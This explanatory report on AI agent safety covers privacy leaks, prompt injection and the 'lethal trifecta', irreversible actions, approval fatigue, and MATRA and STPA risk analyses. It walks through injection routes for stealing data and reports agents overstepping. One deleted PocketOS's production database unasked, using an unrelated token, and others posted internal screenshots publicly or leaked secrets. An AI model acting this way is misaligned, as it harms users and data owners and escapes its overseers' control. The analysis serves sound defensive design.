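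Asking the user improved the results further. GPT-5.4 completed 98.2% of sequences without an unapproved leak and with an adequate task score, but it consulted the user in 89% of steps. Another language model played the user and mostly agreed to whatever the planner proposed. A real person who had to answer that many questions might start agreeing without reading them.

PrivacyFlow does not enforce its plans, so the separate copy of the model that carries out a plan can depart from it. The planner can also misjudge what is sensitive. PrivacyFlow therefore depends on the model's judgement, whereas a missing permission would block the action outright. When Staab and colleagues classified 200 of the leaks that remained with Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half were again cases of too much detail.

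### The lethal trifecta

None of these tests included an attacker. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is concerned with theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent. His argument runs as follows:

1. The agent can read private data.
2. The agent also reads content that an attacker can write, such as incoming email or a public web page.
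3. The model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in that content, because everything reaches it as one sequence of text.
4. The agent can send data out.
5. An attacker can therefore plant instructions that lead the agent to fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Whoever sets up the agent controls these three conditions, but not the model's weakness in telling the user's instructions from those planted in the content. An agent that meets all three conditions can therefore be used to steal data, although Willison notes that a model may obey a planted instruction on one occasion and ignore it on another.

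In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the three capabilities, so removing any one of them stops the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such weaknesses, and writes that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. Such routes are easy to overlook because an agent that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from a web address or show the user a link, and either can carry data to an outsider.

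Users can also create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers. Suppose the dental practice has one tool that reads comments on the booking form, another that opens patient files and a third that sends email. Each is reasonable alone, and no supplier is responsible for all three. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this argument into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

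- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. At a minimum, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should use another reliable check. Including "change state" makes the rule broader than Willison's trifecta, because the rule also covers planted instructions that make an agent delete records or spend money.

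In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads the open web and holds its user's personal details, so a person confirms every booking and payment. In another, a research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely, but it works in an isolated browser without the user's private data. In a third, a coding agent can change a company's live systems, so a filter restricts what the agent reads based on who wrote the content. An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For instance, it may browse first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

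These arrangements differ in strength. The research assistant has little to leak, even if it follows malicious instructions on a web page. The travel assistant's protection depends partly on the user reading each confirmation request before agreeing, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm blindly.

### Agents that need all three

One objection is that the rule excludes much of what people want agents for. In SC Media's *How the ‘Lethal Trifecta’ sets the conditions for stealing data on command*, Gabe Jackson, an engineer at the authorisation company Oso, argues that most useful agents need sensitive data. A customer support agent without access to orders would have to ask customers to re-enter their details. Jackson would keep that access and put stricter controls on untrusted content and the channels through which data can leave. Meta also concedes that some uses fit the rule poorly,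 such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

This objection doesn't refute Willison's argument, since a combination can be both useful and dangerous. Jackson's more helpful suggestion is to apply least privilege task by task, for instance by giving the agent access to a single record instead of a whole table. If a support agent can open only the order of the customer it is serving, an attacker who takes control of it can still steal data, but only that customer's order.

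### How often prompt injection succeeds

Models are also getting better at ignoring planted instructions, which weakens the premise about the model. Developers publish test results in system cards, along with their reasons for releasing the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 figures for three versions of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the September figure for its successor. The table shows the average success rate of indirect attacks, in which the instructions arrive in material such as an email or web page.

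| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |

Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol and 0.01% against Astra. Anthropic also reported progress, writing in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an external company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, reports a further improvement against indirect attacks.

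The fall from 3.77% to 0.21% is large, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 18 attempts at Sol's rate, and after about 330 at Astra's. This assumes that attempts are independent, which is unlikely in practice because a model that resists one attack may well resist others like it. Still, the calculation shows why Willison calls a product that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

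As TechRepublic points out, the published rates are not the probability of a real breach, which also requires private data within reach and a way to send it out. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also used to train Astra to resist such attacks, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more than 0.21% of the time.

### Leaks that need no attacker

A model that ignored every planted instruction could still leak data. In November, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant collected all the variables on the PC, where developers often keep passwords for programs to use, and leaked live passwords. The reported trigger was the missing file, which a better defence against prompt injection would not have fixed. The assistant could not have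 leaked live passwords if none had been kept on the machine, and a rule to stop and ask when a file is missing might also have prevented the leak.

Security researchers at Glow Labs found a similar problem on a much larger scale. Developers had asked coding agents to show that a change to a screen worked, so the agents needed to send screenshots to the code reviewers. GitHub, where the developers kept their code, accepted image uploads for these reviews only through a browser, but the agents worked from a command line. Some agents put the images in public repositories instead. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the images came from more than 300 organisations and included customer billing records.

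The reviewers got their screenshots, so these agents would have passed a test of task success. Under contextual integrity, the type of information was appropriate but the recipients were not, because anyone on the internet could see it. At one manufacturer, the agent created the public repository in a developer's personal account, so the security team, which monitored the company's GitHub organisation, did not see it. Glow Labs began notifying the affected organisations on 9 September 2026 and recommended that security teams, rather than individual developers, decide whether agents may work unattended.

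These agents could also have complied with Meta's Rule of Two. They had private data and a way to publish it, but they could leak the data without processing untrusted content. Meta states that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges.

A confirmation step can itself contribute to a leak. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes findings by the security firm Apiiro about Anthropic's coding agent. To avoid asking developers the same question twice, the agent saved information, sometimes including secrets, in a settings file on their computers. Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in copies of this file in public repositories.

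## Irreversible actions: what cannot be undone

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with the means and time available. The same command can therefore be reversible at one company and irreversible at another. A backup would have let the dental practice restore the son's record in an afternoon, but that would be too late if the dentist were about to give the son an injection and needed to know his allergies.

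*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or prohibitively costly.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever took the action must be able to put that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. They sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule:

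| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
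| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act without explicit authorisation |

### Irreversible does not mean serious

Severity is how much harm an action does, and it varies independently of whether anyone can undo it:

| | Trivial | Grave |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Deleting a shopping list that has a backup | Deleting a hospital's records that have a backup |
| Irreversible | Emailing a colleague a message with a typo | Emailing a patient's diagnosis to their employer |

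The hospital belongs in the grave column even though its records can be restored, because patients may miss treatment in the meantime. An analyst who records only whether an action is reversible would overlook that harm. Requiring approval for every irreversible action would also interrupt people over mistakes as minor as a typo.

Restoring a backup cannot undo a leak, because the harm is that someone has learned the information. When the dental practice's agent emailed the son's treatment details to his father, the practice still had the record, but the father now knew what was in it. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

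*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and observes that "a leaked credential cannot be unread". Changing a leaked password stops anyone from using it later but does not retrieve what an intruder has already copied. Some leaked information, such as a patient's diagnosis, cannot be changed at all. Barriers against leaks therefore have to work before the information leaves.

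### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases how closely to monitor an agent on three factors: severity, reversibility and the agent's affordances. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions.

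High-stakes agents include those that can read sensitive personal data or alter critical code, while agents that schedule or summarise are low-stakes. The classification lists payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible. It lists work in a test environment as reversible, along with actions through other companies' services "with conditional reversibility".

Some common actions can't be classed simply as reversible or irreversible. If a service keeps deleted files for 48 hours, a deletion can be reversed only during that time. An action through another company's service can be reversed only if that company is able and willing to reverse it. If an agent deletes a database at a hosting company, recovery depends on both how long the company keeps deleted data and whether it is able and willing to restore it.

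The two columns are enough for a first sort, but an analyst also needs to record who can undo the action and until when. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme can record both, since it puts recovery that depends on an outside process in R3 and lets a tool's entry include how long the action can be undone.

The Partnership recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, which its report's lead author co-wrote in July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write that such monitoring does not yet exist in a mature form at the scale companies are deploying agents.

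### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The deletion took nine seconds, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026.

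The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day. As Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, tells it, the deletion got past six barriers:

1. Instructions. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its rules told it not to run destructive commands without a request, but the rule it later quoted mentions only commands in Git, a tool for managing versions of code.
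2. Storage of keys. The agent found an API token, a key that lets software give orders to Railway, in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
3. Permissions. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes.
4. Separation of test and live systems. The volume held production data, and the token worked in both environments.
5. Confirmation. Railway carried out the deletion immediately, without asking anyone to confirm it.
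6. Backups. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest backup that Crane could still use was three months old.

The accounts differ on whether Railway offered tokens with narrower powers. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, calling the token involved a "fully permission API token".

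So both companies agree that a token meant for managing domains could delete the database, and they disagree only about whether Crane could have chosen a safer one. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited to one workspace, project or environment, rather than to one kind of operation. A token limited to the staging environment should have kept the agent away from the live data, even if it still allowed deletions.

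Crane also published the agent's written explanation, in which it admitted to guessing. Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. The explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion request, which Crane and Railway both published, is much better evidence of what the agent did.

### What PocketOS got back

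More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup. But Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, and these had survived, although the deletion made them look unavailable on screen.

Leib reports that Crane and Railway both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper contacting Crane. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

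Only Railway could reverse the deletion, and Crane did not know that anyone could. The recovery did not undo the disruption on the Saturday, when people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Another Railway customer later asked for the same recovery in a support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after erasing a database's contents with a command run inside the database. Both events look like an empty database to the owner, but the reply called them "very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's own systems, and Railway keeps a snapshot in case customers want to reverse that kind of deletion.

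### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these judgements. It assessed each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that preceded it. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting customers' data by hand.

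The method has clear limits for this question. Claude could not see what happened after a call, or tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It could also see only part of the customer's wider systems, which usually include any backups. An assessor with only the PocketOS conversation would probably have called the deletion irreversible, because Railway's offsite copies were not mentioned there. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times in one task, and those edits lower the irreversible share.

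A share of 0.8% sounds small, but agents make many calls. If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible and the calls are independent, the chance that a run of 200 calls contains at least one irreversible action is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{200} \approx 0.80$$

The chance passes one half after 87 calls. On average, a run of 200 contains 1.6 irreversible actions.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because an agent that answers customers' emails takes irreversible actions all day, while one that edits code in a test environment may never take any. If all the irreversible actions fell in a tenth of the runs, those runs would average 16 each. The overall average would still be 1.6, but only 10% of runs would include an irreversible action, rather than 80%.

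Most of these actions are what the user wanted, such as sending a correct email to the right person. The 0.8% therefore measures how often an agent could make a permanent mistake, not how often it does.

Among actual mistakes, permanent damage is much more common. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so 40% is probably too high for mistakes in general. Laboratory tests of destructive behaviour, which a later section covers, avoid this selection bias.

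### The case for asking a person first

People can find and repair an agent's reversible mistakes afterwards. The last chance to prevent harm from an irreversible action is just before the agent takes it, so the agent should ask a person then. Asking only about irreversible actions keeps the number of questions low. At Anthropic's rate of irreversible actions, a user would answer one or two questions in a run of 200 calls, rather than one for every call.

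Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion even with the same token, if the person who received the code had read the request.

One objection is that people approve by habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 users of agents before a trial of a new permission system. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three read prompts carefully. Of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval. Thirty-one, some of them among those 80, involved prompts that did not show what a command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains.

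For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference, so tools should not treat it as standing permission. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped.

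Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

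Relying on a user to interrupt the agent works for a coding agent whose edits can be reversed. It would not have helped PocketOS, where one call deleted the database before anyone could have intervened. Anthropic's evidence supports dropping confirmation for reversible actions. People would then see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

Sandboxes, which confine an agent to a restricted area, can further reduce how often it asks for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cuts Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. It adds that this requires a correctly configured sandbox.

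### Deciding which actions are irreversible

An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions needs a reliable list of them. Many tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, have developer labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their five classes and compared them with their own draft ratings. The labels and ratings disagreed on 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, the label would have let the agent proceed without the approval that the draft rating required. For another 41, the label would have triggered a prompt that was unnecessary under the draft rating.

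The draft ratings are also an unreliable standard. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, only 75 of his ratings matched the drafts, and most of the rest were higher. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

A tool's name often does not indicate whether its action can be undone. "Close tab", for example, can be harmless or destructive depending on the browser and the type of form. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text from a rich editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three.

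Treating an unknown action as irreversible is the safe choice, and their software does this, but it leads to more approval prompts. When they applied their rules to recorded runs of ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, 1,904 of 8,761 calls would have required approval. That is more than one in five, compared with the 0.8% that Anthropic's study judged irreversible. The figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the rules also cover some actions that people could reverse or compensate for. Still, a user who sees that many prompts is likely to stop reading them.

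### When harmless steps add up

An agent can also make a later action irreversible. If the dental practice's agent clears out old backups on Monday to free up space and deletes the son's record on Tuesday, a receptionist who sees a prompt mentioning only the deletion would not know that it is now permanent.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in data leaks. In its example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine.

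They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
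| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Better information helped a great deal, but people still approved almost a quarter with the best prompt. The benefit of organising the facts rather than listing them in order is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, with a credible interval that included zero. People in a study also expect to make decisions and have little else to do, so a busy receptionist may do worse.

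The consequence summary also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, this software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Holding actions back

Another response to these objections is to make fewer actions irreversible. In staged execution, the agent works on a provisional copy, and its changes take effect only when someone commits them. The user can then judge the combined result instead of guessing what each command will do.

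Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that works this way. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes remained provisional, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks for permission before an agent opens a sensitive file.

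*Cordon* (2026) applies staging to actions outside the computer, such as emails. It holds them until the whole task has passed a check against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. At the dental practice, the email to the father would have waited in a queue while the deletion was still provisional, and a receptionist who spotted the deletion could have cancelled both. But once Cordon releases an email, people can only try to make up for its effects. Staging also works poorly when an agent needs an answer, such as one from a supplier, before it can continue, because it has to send the question before the whole task can be checked.

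Delayed deletion leaves time to recover data after an agent deletes it. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older route that the PocketOS agent used did not. Railway has since extended the delay to backups and to every deletion made through its API. A confirmation step requires someone to pay attention when the agent acts, while a delay requires someone to notice the deletion within two days. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, but people rarely report losses they haven't noticed. A delay also fails if the agent's key lets it permanently delete the held data, just as a backup fails if the same key can delete it.

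Methods for rolling back changes are still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any.

Undoing an action can erase work done after it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, a company that restores a database backup from two days ago loses every booking it has taken since.

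## Tracing a path from a harm back to its causes

An analyst can start from a possible harm and trace it back to its possible causes while there is still time to add a barrier. The dental practice could have done this before its agent lost a record. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of routes to each harm and scores the tree. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers developed at MIT, uses a map of who controls what. It is designed to find harms that occur when nothing has broken, as well as those that start with a failure.

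### The four stages of MATRA

Van hamme and colleagues based MATRA on a risk assessment guide from NIST, the US standards agency. In their example, a solo developer runs an online booking service with the help of the agent program OpenClaw. The developer sends it instructions through a chat app. The agent reads and answers customers' emails, runs commands on the developer's computer, and can query and change the live database, which also supplies the website, the payment system and the financial reports.

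The analyst first maps the system's programs, its data stores, the outsiders who communicate with it, and the trust boundaries between them. The analyst then uses the map to list the assets to protect. The booking service has seven, including the database, the agent's memory and the access keys. Its customers are also on the list, because anyone who controls the agent can write to them in the developer's name.

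The second stage rates impact. The analyst picks the threat sources, which are the people or conditions that could plausibly cause damage. For the booking service, these are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. The owner then rates how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality (the wrong people read it), integrity (it becomes incorrect) or availability (nobody can use it). "High" means major disruption or heavy losses, with slow or impossible recovery. Van hamme and colleagues identified nine harmful scenarios for the service and rated eight of them High.

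In the third stage, the analyst builds an attack tree for each scenario. The harm is at the top, and below it are the objectives that must all be met for it to occur. Each objective branches into techniques, and each technique into concrete routes through the system. The techniques come from public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, such as those of the non-profits OWASP and MITRE, and the analyst keeps only the routes that the map shows are possible. Data theft has two objectives, redirecting the agent and getting the data out. In an accident, the model's own mistake replaces the redirection.

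The last stage is scoring. The analyst rates the likelihood of each route as low, moderate or high, based on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and how well the existing controls work. An objective takes the rating of its most likely route, since an attacker will choose the easiest one. The scenario takes the rating of its least likely objective, since all of them must succeed. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the rule is

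$$L = \min_{o}\,\max_{r \in o}\,\ell(r), \qquad \text{risk} = L \times I$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the likelihood of route $r$, $o$ ranges over the objectives, and $I$ is the impact. The result lies between 1 and 9.

Unlike multiplying probabilities in a fault tree, taking the lowest rating does not assume that the events are independent. Two events can never happen together more often than the rarer one happens, so this step does not underestimate how often they coincide, even if they share a cause.

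*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds trees similar to MATRA's for a healthcare assistant and divides each path into preconditions, the attack and its impact.

### An accident with no attacker

In the first of two worked examples, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings that are more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the booking is unpaid. The database cancels every old booking, including the paid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the reports show the wrong revenue.

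This harm occurs only if the model writes a faulty command and the command changes the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first step as moderately likely. The second is highly likely because the agent has unrestricted write access. The harm's likelihood is the lower of the two ratings, Moderate (2), which is multiplied by the High impact (3) to give a score of 6. If the agent has read-only access, the database rejects the command, so the likelihood of a change drops to Low (1) and the score to 3.

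The model is as likely to make the mistake as before, so the whole improvement comes from the change in permission. But the developer wanted the agent to cancel the unpaid bookings, which it cannot do with read-only access to the database. MATRA's score includes the fall in risk but not this loss of usefulness. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest holding each change until a person confirms it, which would keep the agent useful, but they do not score that option.

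The score of 6 also depends on MATRA's convention of giving each scenario the highest impact rating from any threat source. The owner rated accidental corruption of the database as Moderate and deliberate corruption as High, so the accident also gets a High rating. With a Moderate rating, it would have scored 4, or 2 with read-only access.

### A customer who wants other customers' data

In the second example, a malicious customer uses prompt injection in a support email to make the agent send out other customers' personal data. Both objectives are highly likely to succeed and the impact is High, so the score is 9.

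The developer could run the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access, which would stop the commands from sending data out. However, the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, and data can also leave in the agent's replies. The most likely remaining route is still rated High for likelihood, so the score stays at 9. It falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts whom the agent can email and filters its replies.

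The first objective stays High throughout, because reading customers' emails is the agent's job. The table shows the ratings for both examples.

| Scenario and controls | Agent goes wrong | Harmful action succeeds | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted bookings, default settings | Moderate | High | High | 6 |
| Corrupted bookings, read-only access | Moderate | Low | High | 3 |
| Stolen customer data, default settings | High | High | High | 9 |
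| Stolen customer data, sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| Stolen customer data, sandbox and restricted channels | High | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox closes a route, but the score in the last column doesn't change until every equally easy route is closed. Scoring this way is reasonable when an attacker can switch routes, but a developer who looked only at that column might conclude that the sandbox is useless. Van hamme and colleagues recommend also looking at the full attack surface, meaning all the feasible routes together, where closing one does count.

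The scale is also too coarse to separate well-protected systems. A scenario with High impact scores at least 3 however good the controls are, and eight of the nine scenarios here have High impact.

Different harms to the same asset can need different barriers. In a third scenario, a competitor gets the agent to overload the database with resource-heavy queries. Read-only access would not help, because these queries only read data. Limiting each query's running time and resource use, and the number of queries that can run at once, lowers the scenario's score from 9 to 3.

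### MATRA's limits

A tree contains only the routes its analyst knew about or found in a catalogue. Van hamme and colleagues accept this, but argue that the structure makes gaps easy to locate. When someone publishes a new technique, the analyst can see immediately which objectives and scenarios it affects. This makes the tree easier to update, but the tree still cannot reveal unpublished techniques.

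The likelihoods are expert judgements. Van hamme and colleagues respond that the coarse scales limit the subjectivity and that other people can check the rating at each point in the tree. They add that results from attack tests or operational logs could improve the ratings. A second expert can dispute a recorded rating, but on a three-step scale one changed rating can move the score a long way. If the reviewer thought the faulty booking command highly likely, the accident would score 9 instead of 6. MATRA's table for combining attacker ratings would have produced that result, but a separate rule for accidents keeps the likelihood at Moderate.

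Using only the likelihood of the most likely route can also underestimate the risk when there are many routes. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65%, but the highest likelihood for any single route is still 10%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may understate risk when several moderate routes interact. They say that looking at the full attack surface partly makes up for this, and they leave a formal solution to future work.

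The MATRA paper applies the method to only one agent working alone, and suggests that a group of agents that communicate might require extensions. It also leaves out privacy-specific analysis, which it describes as an important complement. This omission matters when the right person receives too much detail, because such a leak may involve neither an attacker nor an obviously compromised asset.

### When nothing has failed

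Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, describe a problem on Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

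The device and the ferries did what their designers intended. Leveson and Thomas argue that older methods would miss such accidents because those methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, whereas accidents can also come from interactions between components "none of which may have failed". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of fault trees and event trees, and adds that these methods assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

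This is partly a criticism of how people use the older methods. The logic of a fault tree doesn't require every box to be a failure. A tree for the dental practice can include a credential that allows deletion, even though the credential works as the database's designers intended. But an analyst who fills in a tree by asking what could break is unlikely to include conditions that aren't failures, such as the car being on a ferry.

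### STPA on a calendar agent

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe STPA as working backwards from harms to safety requirements, then to the controls that should enforce them and the ways those controls could fail. They recommend it for any product that contains a machine-learning model, even one that looks harmless.

An example from *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works. A simple agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools to list events, change events and send email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent moves it and sends a notification email that reveals the medical appointment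 to colleagues.

There was no attacker, each tool worked as intended, and the user even confirmed the new time. Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA to derive requirements for this agent, but the example is simple enough to take through all four steps of the full method.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. For an agent that emails updates about a user's meeting, one loss is a leak of private information, because the user values privacy. Another is a late update, because the other people in the meeting value prompt notice. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as an outgoing email that contains private details. The analyst then writes a constraint to prevent each hazard. In this case, emails must not contain private details unless the user has authorised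 it.

The analyst draws the control structure, a map of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The user controls the agent, and the agent controls the calendar and the email account. The calendar returns lists of events, and the agent reports to the user. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. At the dental practice, the agent's process model contained only one John Evans, although there were two.

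**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and looks for situations in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which that can happen:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example on the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| It is absent | The agent moves the meeting but does not tell Bob |
| It is wrong for the situation | The email to Bob includes the medical appointment |
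| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent tells Bob about the new time before the user has agreed to it |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The user lets the agent move meetings during a busy week, and the permission never expires |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. Sending an email does not have one, but a permission does.

Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which are the reasons each unsafe command might occur. The agent could put the appointment in the email because the calendar tool gives it the full details of every event without marking which ones Bob may see. The user might not catch this because the agent asked about the new time and did not show the text of the email. A design change could address each of these causes, even though no part of the system is broken.

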